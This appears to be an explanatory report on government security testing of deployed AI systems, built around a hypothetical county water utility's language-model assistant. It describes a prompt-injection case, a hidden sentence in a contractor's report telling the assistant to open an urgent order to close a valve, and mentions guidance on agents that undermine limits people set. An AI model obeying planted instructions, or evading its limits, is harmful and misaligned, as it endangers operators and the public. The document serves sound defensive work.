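# Government security testing of AI systems after deployment, and the support it gives non-federal organisations

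## What is post-deployment security testing of an AI system?

Post-deployment security testing of an AI system is an attempt to find exploitable weaknesses in a system that is already in use. An organisation's own staff, a hired firm or a government agency can do it. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps to protect federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and water supplies. According to *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa that CISA published in November 2024, the agency also helps federal and non-federal partners to test AI systems after deployment. Non-federal organisations are states, localities, tribes, companies and non-profit bodies.

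### An assistant at a county water utility

In a hypothetical example, a county water utility buys an assistant that runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce written replies to written input. Staff ask it about pump manuals, inspection reports and letters from suppliers. The assistant looks up the relevant documents and drafts an answer. When a report describes a fault, it can also open a maintenance order in the utility's work-management software.

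The AI model is the trained component that produces the text. A developer trained it, and a vendor built the assistant around it and sold the product to the county (one company may do both). The AI system includes the model, the vendor's software, the document store, the account the assistant uses to open orders, that account's permissions, and the staff who read the answers and approve the work. The utility is the operator, the organisation that runs the system for its own purposes. Deployment means putting the system into real use. It also refers to the resulting installation, so a hospital that bought the same product would have a different deployment.

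Some weaknesses arise only when the system is installed. Suppose the IT department gave the assistant's account the rights of a maintenance supervisor because that was the quickest way to make the connection work. The assistant can now close orders and change their priority as well as open them, which nobody intended. The document store might also include a folder where outside contractors upload their reports, so anyone with a contractor's login can add text that the model may read. The vendor's engineer might have left a trial interface open to the internet without a password. The model's developer would not find these weaknesses by testing the model, because the account, the folder and the interface exist only in this county.

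Even a small installation has many such parts. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advised organisations to catalogue every "non-human identity" in an AI system: service accounts, access keys, delegation tokens and trust relations between services. He also advised them to map the system's data flows from end to end, including the sources it retrieves documents from, its inputs and outputs, and any feedback loops. Saul was writing about preparing for incidents, but a tester would want the same inventory before starting work.

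Federal agencies also recommend testing more than the model. In October 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's centre for AI evaluation issued voluntary guidance on the environments in which developers test their models. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that security teams should assess the surrounding software, the host machine and the wider network as well as the language model. A trade-press column, The Cipher Brief's *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy*, similarly says that companies that create models mainly test the models, while companies that customise them must also test their own data, integrations and business context. The water utility needs this broader testing as soon as it connects its documents.

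### Methods of testing

Vulnerability scanning is an automated search for known weaknesses in systems that the scanner can reach. At the utility, a scan from the internet might find the forgotten trial interface, or an outdated web server that the assistant runs on. It would probably miss the account with a supervisor's rights, because excessive rights are not a published product flaw.

Configuration testing checks settings, permissions and access rules against what is safe and what the operator intended. A tester who compared the account's rights with the assistant's tasks would quickly find the excess rights, without attacking anything.

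Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to exploit weaknesses within an agreed scope. A penetration tester at the utility might log in as a contractor, upload a report, and try to make it trigger a maintenance order that no employee requested. The scope would specify whether the tester may open a real order or must work on a copy of the software.

The usual technique for that attempt is prompt injection, an attack that gets the AI system to follow instructions placed in text it reads. For example, the contractor's report could include a sentence, in white letters on a white page, telling the assistant to open an urgent work order to close a certain valve. The model receives both the employee's question and the report as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which words are instructions it should follow. The harm depends on what the assistant can do in that installation. An assistant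 that can only read gives the employee a strange answer, while one that can open work orders may cause a crew to drive out to the valve.

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs play the adversary. In ordinary network security, the term usually implies a broad exercise in which the team picks its own route towards a goal and the defenders may have no warning. Spring and Bawa defined AI red teaming differently, as the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. They placed it within testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the established framework for checking that software is fit for purpose. Their definition requires the testers to be independent but does not specify how they work, as the older usage does. The same post also uses the older sense when it lists red teaming among the security services that CISA already provides. An operator offered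 "red teaming" therefore knows little about the service until the agency explains what its testers will do.

### Security and safety

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, defines security and safety separately, and Spring and Bawa adopted its definitions. Security is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to harm or damage a system. A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

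An AI system can be unsafe even when nobody has breached its security. Suppose the utility's document store holds two editions of a chemical dosing manual, and the assistant quotes the superseded one when an employee asks how much chlorine a tank needs. The answer could endanger people's health, even though no attacker was involved and the system might have withstood everything a penetration tester tried. Security can also fail without putting anyone in danger, as when an intruder reads the staff's holiday calendar through the assistant.

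The overlap between security and safety is especially relevant to critical infrastructure. Spring and Bawa singled out cybersecurity weaknesses that someone could exploit to cause a safety failure, and the injected order to close a valve would be an example. A security test is well suited to finding such weaknesses, but poorly suited to finding problems like the old manual unless its scope also covers wrong answers that arise without an attack.

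### Monitoring, audit and incident response

Security testing is easily confused with monitoring, which is continuing observation of how a system behaves in ordinary operation, including the number of orders it opens, the errors staff report and activity at odd hours. Testers stage attacks, whereas a monitoring team waits for events to occur. Methods for monitoring AI remain unsettled. NIST (2026) drew on three 2025 workshops and a literature review for its report AI 800-4, which records repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

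An audit compares an organisation's controls and records with a written standard. An auditor at the utility would ask for the policy on service accounts and for proof that someone reviews them. The utility could pass with its papers in order while the hidden sentence in the contractor's report still worked. Audit and testing can complement each other, and in the October 2026 guidance the agencies recommended both. As Johnson reported, they urged leading AI companies to work with independent external auditors, who would assess the companies' controls and their monitoring of AI agents under test. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks through a series of its own actions.)

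Incident response begins when something has gone wrong, or seems to have, and aims to contain the damage and restore service. The October guidance is mainly about incident response. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes its ten voluntary practices in five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The practices address developers whose agents act without instruction and undermine the limits people have set. A water utility is outside that audience, but it would face some of the same decisions, such as who may switch off the assistant's account and how to write work orders in the meantime. A test beforehand can show whether anyone would notice the intrusion in time to make those decisions.

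### Tests of a model and tests of an installation

A model-level test examines a model or an AI product, usually by arrangement with its developer, and the results are relevant to everyone who uses it. A deployment-level test examines one organisation's installation, including its configuration, data and connections. Both kinds of test can take place after deployment.

The Commerce Department's centre works mostly at model level. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before deployment and assessment after it. The centre can test a model without an agreement if the developer has published the model's trained parameters for anyone to download. NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of one such open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

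An operator can run a model-level test too. The Energy Department's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built the Mjölnir AI Testbed, a platform where utilities, grid operators, vendors and researchers in the energy sector can upload a model and run attacks against it. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, the platform measures how vulnerable the model is to manipulation and information leaks, and it lets users compare models on the same terms. That comparison could help an electric utility choose a product. The utility could not tell from the score what the model would be able to access once connected to its own records and control rooms.

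CISA's red-team assessments work at deployment level. In August 2026 the agency published lessons from two of them, at critical infrastructure organisations that had requested the tests. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that at one organisation the team broke into several workstations, gained higher privileges across the network and moved on to further systems without the security operations centre (the staff who watch for intrusions) raising an alarm. At the other, the centre detected and isolated the first intrusion. The team then continued from an "assumed breach", starting from a foothold inside the network as though an attack had already succeeded, and the defenders intercepted some of its later activity.

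The CISA advisory covers IT, cloud and industrial control networks, so it is evidence about how CISA tests rather than about AI. It does show that the results of testing one deployment may not apply to another. CISA's testers reached nearly opposite findings at two organisations, and much of the difference came from how the defenders detected and handled the intrusion. Results could differ just as widely between two utilities using the same AI assistant. Findings about the model itself apply more widely, because a model that is easily manipulated by injected text will have that weakness at every site, but how much the weakness matters depends on what each site has connected to the model.

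### CISA's statement of November 2024

Jonathan Spring, then CISA's deputy chief AI officer, wrote the 2024 post with Divjot Singh Bawa, a strategic adviser at the agency. It appeared on 26 November, judging by Edwards's (2024) report the next day, *CISA Says Software TEVV Can Be Used for AI System Evaluation*. Spring and Bawa spend most of the post arguing that AI testing is a branch of software testing. Towards the end, they describe CISA's own work on AI security evaluation in three workstreams.

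The first is testing before deployment. CISA was a founding member of the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, which NIST's AI Safety Institute led. CISA was to supply expertise in cybersecurity testing and help build evaluation methods and benchmarks that fit with existing security tests. It planned to rely for much of this work on its vulnerability management staff, who already provide its Cyber Hygiene scanning service and its Risk and Vulnerability Assessments.

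In the second workstream, CISA gives federal and non-federal partners technical assistance after deployment, under its general authority to assist with cybersecurity. Spring and Bawa gave penetration testing, vulnerability scanning and configuration testing as examples. They said partners had already begun to ask for penetration tests and technical security tests of large language models, and that CISA expected demand to grow as more partners took up AI tools. They also said that CISA often looks, without being asked, for vulnerabilities that affect critical infrastructure.

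Third, CISA works with NIST on standards. It contributes operational experience to help make standards for AI security testing practical, and it builds its own services on those standards. Spring and Bawa also stated that CISA's security evaluation services include AI systems. That may be the most useful point in the post for an operator, because the water utility would not need a special AI programme if an ordinary assessment of its network could cover the assistant.

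The post provides limited evidence. It shows that CISA claimed the work as its own and that some partners wanted it. However, Spring and Bawa did not give the number of requests, name any partners, describe a completed test of a language model, or report any results. It is unclear from the post whether CISA's testers had yet examined any language-model system for a non-federal organisation.

The statement also dates from 2024, and its present standing is uncertain. CISA still listed the post among its key AI publications in January 2025, but a public restatement or withdrawal since then is hard to find. CISA's AI work in 2026 has mostly dealt with other subjects. In June an executive order instructed the agency to ease access to cybersecurity tools and services for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Federal News Network's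 *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026) explains that those tools may include advanced AI models where appropriate. The order thus promotes AI as a defensive tool, which is different from testing the AI that a utility has installed. The October guidance dealt with developers' test environments. On 30 November CISA issued an alert about attackers who use AI agents to speed up intrusions. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the alert advises organisations to reduce their exposure to the internet, improve detection and rehearse response plans.

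None of these documents contradicts the 2024 offer. The August advisory shows that CISA still tests installations at the owner's request. If these assessments still cover AI systems, the utility could ask for one that includes its assistant. However, this is an inference from two separate documents, and CISA has since gone through a change of administration and heavy cuts.

### The US bodies and their names

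CISA is the body that deals with operators. It coordinates the national protection of critical infrastructure and leads on the day-to-day cybersecurity of federal civilian agencies. NIST writes definitions, guidelines and standards. Its centre for evaluating models is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and checks of adversaries' models for backdoors, but not testing an individual operator's installation. The NSA, an intelligence agency within the defence department, has a Super Intelligence Security Center that helped to write the October guidance. The Energy Department provides the Mjölnir testbed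 for its own sector.

The White House has brought some of this work closer to itself. The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigned duties on the secure deployment of the most advanced models to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with presidential advisers. In October the news website The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. CNA relayed the report but had no immediate confirmation from the White House or the Commerce Department. CISA has been absent from public discussion of the president's new AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

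Name changes make these agencies' documents harder to follow in sequence. The Commerce Department's centre opened as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to an online reference entry, *US AI Safety Institute*. It appears as CAISSI in reports from October 2026 onwards. The last change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" wherever the law allows.

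The order changes the term but not what it covers. Its full text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "SI" the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence until the president or Congress adopts another, and agencies need not change documents they have already issued. An "SI system" in the October guidance is therefore the same as an AI system in CISA's 2024 post, and the water utility's assistant also meets the order's definition. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an AI that surpasses people at every mental task, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warns of confusion between the two senses.

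## What help can a non-federal organisation get, and on what terms?

A non-federal organisation can ask CISA to test its systems, advise it on managing risk and help it respond to an attack. The help is free and voluntary on both sides, so CISA may turn down the request and the organisation may ignore the findings. Tests of AI systems can be harder to arrange, because an operator often has no right to authorise tests of everything its AI system depends on.

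### The legal basis

CISA's main authority is section 659 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, which sets up a centre within CISA and lists its functions. Under paragraph (c)(6), the centre provides technical assistance, risk management support and incident response "upon request" to federal and non-federal entities. The help must relate to cybersecurity risks, incidents, defensive measures or "cyber threat indicators", which are signs of an attack such as a known malicious address. It can include identifying the attacker and repairing the damage.

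Section 659 does not mention AI, but the water utility's assistant is software running on an information system, so a weakness that an attacker could exploit in it is a cybersecurity risk. Spring and Bawa relied on this kind of general authority when they described CISA's help with AI systems in 2024. The section does not require CISA to have testers who know how to attack a language model, or to offer AI tests at all.

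Section 655 of the U.S. Code is older and narrower. It provides for CISA to give state and local governments analysis and warnings about threats to critical information systems, as appropriate, even if they have not asked. Private companies that own or operate such systems can get the same help on request. The section also covers crisis support and, on request, technical assistance with plans for recovering from a major failure.

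CISA provides help under section 659(c)(6) only on request, so it cannot use that paragraph to impose a test on the utility. It also cannot order a repair afterwards. Congress made explicit in 2014 and again in 2021, in provisions printed as notes to the section in the U.S. Code, that no private entity has to ask for assistance or carry out CISA's recommendations. The 2014 provision applies even to entities that asked for help. The notes do not mention counties, but nothing in section 659 requires a county to accept a test. A sector regulator may have its own powers, and some authorities in the European Union can compel tests.

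CISA can also refuse to help, because assistance is at the "sole and unreviewable discretion" of its director. Helping one organisation doesn't give any other a right to similar help. If CISA tested a neighbouring utility's assistant but declined to test the county's, the county could not appeal under section 659.

Unlike the county, federal civilian agencies must follow CISA's directives. In December 2024 CISA required them to identify certain cloud tenants (an organisation's own partitions of a shared cloud service), install assessment tools and change their settings to match its secure baselines. CISA could only recommend the same settings to the county.

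CISA can sometimes act without an invitation, because section 659 also gives it the function of detecting vulnerabilities that relate to critical infrastructure. If it finds a vulnerable system on the internet and cannot tell who owns it, it can subpoena the information needed to find out. Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems, and cannot cover personal devices such as home computers. Within seven days of receiving the information, CISA must notify any owner it identifies. The notice must explain that replying is voluntary, and CISA's procedures cannot require the owner to act. CISA might learn of the trial interface that the vendor's engineer left open in this way, but finding it from the internet would not give CISA permission to enter the system behind it.

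A new federal reporting rule concerns cyberattacks that have already happened and does not require companies to let CISA test anything, though it may cause some confusion. According to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule is expected to take effect in early 2027 and will require many critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

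### Requesting a test

An organisation applies on CISA's *Assessments Service Request Form*, which cites section 659(c)(6) and states that supplying the information is voluntary. The applicant names a contact, selects a critical infrastructure sector and ticks the kinds of assets it wants assessed. The choices are information technology, operational technology (systems that control physical equipment), cloud infrastructure and virtual environments, with no category for AI.

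The utility could tick the box for information technology or cloud infrastructure, but CISA would not learn about the assistant from either. The utility would need to mention the assistant when it discusses the scope with CISA. Otherwise the testers might spend their time on web servers and staff passwords and never examine the assistant's account or document store.

The published eligibility terms are broad. In earlier fact sheets, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) offered tests to all levels of government and to private companies in critical infrastructure. The request form, from a 2024 filing, also lists "private organizations" without limiting them to critical infrastructure. A rural hospital would qualify under either description.

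Capacity is the tighter limit. CISA's *Cyber Services Fact Sheet*, from September 2023, warns that availability is limited. CISA manages its queues so that no sector takes a disproportionate share and the resulting data represent the whole country. Under Section 659, the centre must also prioritise by risk. Neither rule guarantees the utility an early test just because its assistant can open work orders.

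Scanning is quicker to arrange than a test by people. On an archived page, *Free Cybersecurity Services and Tools*, CISA promised to start scanning within 72 hours of receiving the paperwork and to begin reporting within two weeks. CISA's *Cybersecurity Assessments Summary* gives separate waiting times for the other services.

The organisation also has to decide who may accept the offer on its behalf. At one city, the IT department submitted a short staff report, *CISA Network Vulnerability scanning services*, which recommended an agreement allowing CISA to scan the city's networks. It noted that the service cost nothing and listed declining the agreement as the only alternative. A request to attack an AI assistant would need a fuller report, since the officials approving it would have to consider disruption to staff and the vendor's rights.

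### Authorisation and rules of engagement

Penetration testers use many of the same methods as criminals, so they need written authorisation for their work to be lawful. According to CISA's assessments summary, scanning requires a signed agreement letter, while tests in which people try to break in require formal rules of engagement. These rules set out what the testers may attack and how, when they will work and whom they will contact if something goes wrong.

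The most detailed public account of an engagement is a set of DHS fact sheets that were in circulation by 2020, including *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment*. After an organisation makes a request, the testing team briefs it and sends it documents to sign. The two sides then confirm a schedule, choose a trusted point of contact and agree the services, scope and logistics in one or more calls. For red-team assessments, which the set also covers, the organisation appoints a "trusted agent". The sheets are old, but a later CISA-branded sheet for the scanning service describes the same sequence from request to signed documents and reports.

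A Risk and Vulnerability Assessment takes ten working days, with one week of testing from outside the network and one from inside. A remote penetration test can last up to six weeks, and a red-team assessment 90 days. After the ten-day assessment, the team presents its initial findings in person or by call, delivers a written report within ten days and follows up on repairs after 180 days. During remote tests, it discloses critical findings immediately. CISA can use the 180-day follow-up to remind a busy IT department of unfinished repairs, but it cannot penalise an organisation for not completing them.

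Standard rules of engagement would need additions for the utility's assistant. An agreement that lists only network addresses would leave unclear whether testers may upload a false contractor's report or whether the assistant may act on it. The utility should specify which accounts the testers may use, which documents they may place in the store, and who can halt the test if a false order reaches a maintenance crew. It should also decide how the testers will remove their documents afterwards, because a hidden instruction left in the store could cause trouble long after the test.

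These assessments are for organisations that want to find weaknesses before an attacker does. DHS ruled out using them to respond to an incident. If the utility suspected that someone had already manipulated its assistant, it would instead ask for one of the incident response teams that section 659 requires the centre to maintain. The team may include specialists from private companies, but only after the organisation has been notified and has approved their involvement.

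### Confidentiality

A test report can show an attacker how to break into the organisation that commissioned it. DHS promised in its fact sheets that its testers would not share attributable information, meaning anything that can be traced to a particular organisation, without that organisation's written consent. The testers could use anonymised results to study and publish reports on trends across the organisations they had assessed. CISA's later scanning sheet contains the same terms.

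Under these terms, CISA could report that several utilities had given AI assistants excessive permissions, but it would need the county's consent to name the county. Anonymity may be harder to preserve while AI deployments are uncommon. If only two water utilities in a state use a certain assistant, naming the product and the sector could reveal where the test took place. The utility can ask to see CISA's proposed description of its case before agreeing to publication.

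Organisations may also worry that their regulators will see the results. Puerto Rico's Office of the Insurance Commissioner encouraged the companies it licenses to sign up for CISA's scans. Its *Subscribe at no cost* page assured them that CISA sends the report only to the organisation's registered contact, not to the regulator.

Section 659 requires the centre to safeguard information about cybersecurity risks and incidents against unauthorised disclosure. In its autumn 2022 services catalogue, CISA also told organisations that they would receive Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) protections when they used its services. These protections come from the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which covers security information that organisations voluntarily give the government under certain conditions. The Act exempts that information from release under the federal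 Freedom of Information Act and restricts its use in civil lawsuits.

The utility should still ask CISA to confirm in writing that the protection covers its test report, including any sections about the AI product. PCII rules mainly govern what the government does with information it receives. The state's public records law may also apply to the county's own copy. Such laws often have an exemption for security matters, which the county's lawyer would need to check before the report arrived.

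### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they voluntarily share information about cyber threats with the government and with one another. People in the field often call the law "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA. It is relevant when an organisation wants to share evidence of an attack, including evidence found during a test. The agency's authority to carry out the test comes from section 659 and does not depend on the 2015 law remaining in force.

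The cyber information-sharing law lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, before Congress extended it to 30 September (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The House passed that bill by 370 votes to 48 (ExecutiveGov, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*).

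Industry groups want a longer renewal. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November in support of section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill, which would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The section would also require the government to remain able to give voluntary technical assistance to non-federal organisations that use shared threat information. The Senate had not begun floor debate on its version of the bill when the letter was sent. Separately, Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns.

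Another lapse in the law could affect programmes that depend on companies sharing information. The Treasury's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, brings companies and agencies together to find and fix vulnerabilities quickly in response to advances in AI. In a July letter reported by Federal News Network, industry associations told House leaders that the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" without the law. The associations are lobbying for renewal, but they said the administration holds the same view. The water utility should check that the law is in force before relying on its protections to share threat information.

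### When a vendor runs the model

The utility can authorise tests of what it owns and controls. But its assistant may send each question to a model on the vendor's servers, and the vendor may rent that model from a developer and run its own software on another company's cloud. Section 659 does not let CISA consent for any of these companies.

The following table applies this to the assistant. The actual requirements would depend on the contracts.

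| Part of the system | Who controls it | Whose agreement the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Document store and the assistant's account | The utility | The utility's |
| Work-management software | The utility, or a software company that hosts it | The utility's, and the host's if the test goes beyond permitted use |
| The assistant's application | The vendor | The vendor's, unless its terms already allow the test |
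| The model | The vendor or a separate developer | That of the company hosting the model, unless its terms already allow the test |
| Cloud servers | The cloud provider | The provider's, often through published rules on customer testing |
| Other customers' data | Those customers and the vendor | The utility cannot authorise access, so the scope should exclude it |

Checking the assistant's permissions is fairly simple, because a tester can compare the account's rights with its intended tasks without sending the model anything. Testing for prompt injection is more difficult because it involves the vendor's model. When a tester uploads a false report containing a hidden instruction to the utility's document store, the model reads that instruction on the vendor's servers, even though the tester hasn't broken into them. If the vendor's terms prohibit attempts to get around the model's safeguards,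 the test could breach the utility's contract. The vendor's monitoring might also flag the test as a real attack and suspend the account, leaving staff without the assistant.

Even the vendor's permission may not be enough. If the vendor uses a developer's model under terms that prohibit such attacks, it cannot waive those terms alone. The utility should ask the vendor either to confirm in writing that it has the right to permit the test or to get the developer's agreement.

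CISA's existing services already deal with systems run by others to some extent. In a presentation on the agency's services, Robinson (2023) noted that web application tests can include third-party websites. This leaves open what the third party must sign, and it offers little guidance on a language model that several companies supply in layers and many customers share.

If the vendor refuses, CISA could still examine the utility's permissions, document store and network connections, and the vendor could supply results from its own tests of the model. The vendor might also provide a separate copy of the assistant for testing, though the results would be less informative if the copy lacked the utility's data and connections. An operator has more bargaining power before it buys the product, when it can ask for a contract term that permits security tests by a government agency or an independent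 firm and names a contact who will keep the account open during them.

A utility that runs an open-weight model on its own servers avoids much of this problem because testers don't need to send the attack to an outside company. The utility still has to comply with the model's licence and the terms of any connected software.

Consent to the test should also cover what happens to the results. Suppose the testers find a weakness in the vendor's application that affects every customer. The vendor needs the details to repair it, but under its confidentiality terms CISA cannot share attributable information without the utility's consent. The utility, in turn, may have promised the vendor not to disclose faults in the product. If CISA, the utility and the vendor agree before testing begins on who may see the results, a serious finding is less likely to be held back by a dispute.

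### Services and guidance

CISA's help includes hands-on tests, advice and channels for sharing information. The table describes the main forms of support and whether their published descriptions mention AI. Some of these descriptions are several years old, and CISA withdrew some services in 2026, so an organisation needs to confirm what is still available.

| Support | What it involves | How it helps to manage risk | AI named in the description? |
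|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Hygiene scanning | Repeated automated checks of internet-facing systems | Finds exposed systems and known weaknesses early | No |
| Risk and Vulnerability Assessment | Penetration tests and a review of settings | Shows which weaknesses people can exploit and ranks them by severity | No |
| Remote penetration test | Attempts to break in from the internet | Tests outside defences at lower cost, with less knowledge of the organisation | No |
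| Red-team assessment | A long imitation of a skilled attacker | Tests whether defenders notice and respond | No |
| Architecture review | Study of network design, settings, logs and traffic | Finds unsafe connections between systems | No |
| Exercises | Staff work through an imagined incident | Reveals gaps in plans and decision-making | No, though a scenario could involve AI |
| Joint AI guidance | Published advice from several agencies | Helps operators set up and run AI securely | Yes |
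| AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook | Procedures for sharing information about AI threats | Allows one organisation's experience to warn others | Yes |
| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | Passing a weakness to whoever can repair it | Gets faults fixed for other users too | Not in section 659, but the playbook covers AI vulnerabilities |

AI does not appear in Robinson's 2023 list of ten assessment services. An operator can still cite Spring and Bawa's later statement that these services cover AI systems, but it should ask what experience the assigned team has with language models.

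Scanning is the easiest service to obtain but the least likely to reveal a fault specific to AI. CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services* covers systems with fixed public internet addresses, so the scan would not reach the assistant's internal account or its document store. It might not cover the vendor's servers either, because the organisation supplies the list of targets. The service rescans systems within scope after 12 hours if it found a critical weakness, after 24 hours if it found a high-severity one, and after seven days if it found none.

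State and local governments can get some additional help. Under section 659, CISA may run exercises with them, train their staff and help them put security tools in place, on request and as far as practicable. Its 2025 guide to these resources, from CISA (2025), also describes a bimonthly call on which state and local bodies receive current advice on cyber defence. Some support once came through the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation, but CISA's cooperative agreement with it ended on 30 September 2025. After that, *CISA Strengthens Commitment to SLTT Governments* listed grants and CISA's own free services among the support that remained. (SLTT stands for state, local, tribal and territorial.)

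The joint guidance addresses AI most directly. CISA's list of AI publications describes *Deploying AI Systems Securely* as advice for organisations that deploy and operate AI systems developed elsewhere. The NSA's AI security centre produced it in 2024 with CISA and other US and foreign partners. It closely fits the water utility, which did not train the model but does control its permissions and connections. A companion document, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, is for providers, whether they build a system from scratch or on top of someone else's tools. These would include the assistant's vendor.

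Two later publications deal with narrower problems. Guidance on AI data security, from May 2025, covers protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems, including against tampering. The utility could apply it to the folder where contractors upload reports. In December 2025 CISA and its partners issued principles for using AI in operational technology, such as the equipment that controls pumps and valves, advising operators to keep people in oversight roles and to plan for the AI system failing. This advice would become relevant if the utility ever wanted to connect its assistant to the controls, where a mistake could change the water supply with no maintenance crew in between.

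Guidance can reach far more organisations than a team of testers can visit, and it requires no agreement with a vendor. But an operator has to interpret and apply it, and CISA does not check the result unless the operator also gets a test.

The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA (2025) released in January 2025, explains how AI providers, developers and adopters can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which protections apply, and what CISA will do with the information. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies and other governments, produced it. The utility would count as an adopter. If someone planted a hidden instruction in its document store, the utility could follow the playbook to report the attack, and CISA could warn others that use similar assistants.

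Disclosing a weakness that has no repair yet is different from sharing evidence of an attack with other defenders. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a weakness reports it privately to the supplier, and the parties agree when to publish the details, usually once a repair is available. Section 659 authorises policies and procedures for coordinating such disclosures, and directs CISA, on request, to help state and local bodies develop their own. In July 2026 CISA and international partners issued guidance on disclosure programmes (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

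When an AI system has a flaw, the parties first have to establish who can fix it. The vendor could correct an application that exposes one customer's documents to another, but only the utility could remove the excess rights it gave the assistant's account. A model's susceptibility to prompt injection may have no complete fix, but the developer might reduce it through further training while each operator limits what the assistant can do. CISA can bring these parties together, but under section 659 it cannot compel any of them to act.

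## How is a deployed AI system tested, step by step?

A full test of a deployed AI system begins with an inventory of its parts and ends with a check that the repairs work. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance, divides the job into eight steps in *AI security testing*: set the scope, understand the system, identify threats, design attacks, run them, assess the risks, plan repairs and retest. Its separate AI Testing Guide contains repeatable test cases for the application, model, infrastructure and data. The guide reached version 1.0 in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*.

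Official US standards for this work are unfinished. NIST is writing "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists language-model assistants and single AI agents among the planned subjects. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) gives 2027 as the target for completing the series.

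The example of the water utility's assistant shows how the steps fit together. No such test took place, and the findings, counts and ratings are fictional. The example assumes that the utility, the vendor and the model's developer have all agreed to the test.

### Inventory and data flows

The testers first list everything the assistant depends on. The list includes the model and its version, the vendor's application, the document store, the search component that picks passages from the store, the account that opens maintenance orders, and the work-management software. They ask the IT department and the vendor for this information, then compare the answers with the accounts and connections they find themselves. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators to ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, which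 is a list of a product's components, and to find out where the AI models are hosted.

The testers then draw the path that information takes. An employee types a question, and the search component retrieves passages that seem relevant. The vendor's application combines the passages with the question and its own standing instructions, then sends everything to the model. The model returns an answer, sometimes with a request to open an order. The application passes that request to the work-management software, which carries it out under the assistant's account.

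The testers mark each point on the diagram where information arrives from someone the utility trusts less than its own staff. A contractor's report enters through the upload folder, but it doesn't reach the model until an employee asks a related question, perhaps weeks later.

They also look for any path to the pumps and valves. CISA notes that operators typically use large language models on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the control network. It encourages designs in which the control network sends data out and the AI system has no lasting access to that network. The utility's assistant has no connection to the controls, so a false order can affect the water supply only if a person acts on it.

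The record from this stage is a dated inventory, the diagram, and a copy of the settings and version numbers. It may omit parts of the system that staff have forgotten or the vendor hasn't disclosed, such as a second model that summarises long documents. It may also go out of date during the test if the vendor updates the product.

### Threat model

A threat model sets out who might attack the system, how they could reach it and what they would gain. The testers use it to decide where to spend their time.

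| Attacker | Route | Aim | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal on the internet | The vendor's forgotten trial interface | Steal documents or passwords | Extortion, or a way into other systems |
| Dishonest contractor, or someone with a stolen contractor login | A report uploaded to the document store | Cause a false maintenance order | A wasted trip or an interrupted water supply |
| Employee | Ordinary questions to the assistant | Read records or take actions beyond their own rights | Loss of privacy, or unauthorised changes |
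| Intruder at the vendor | A tampered product update | Reach many customers at once | Harm at several utilities |

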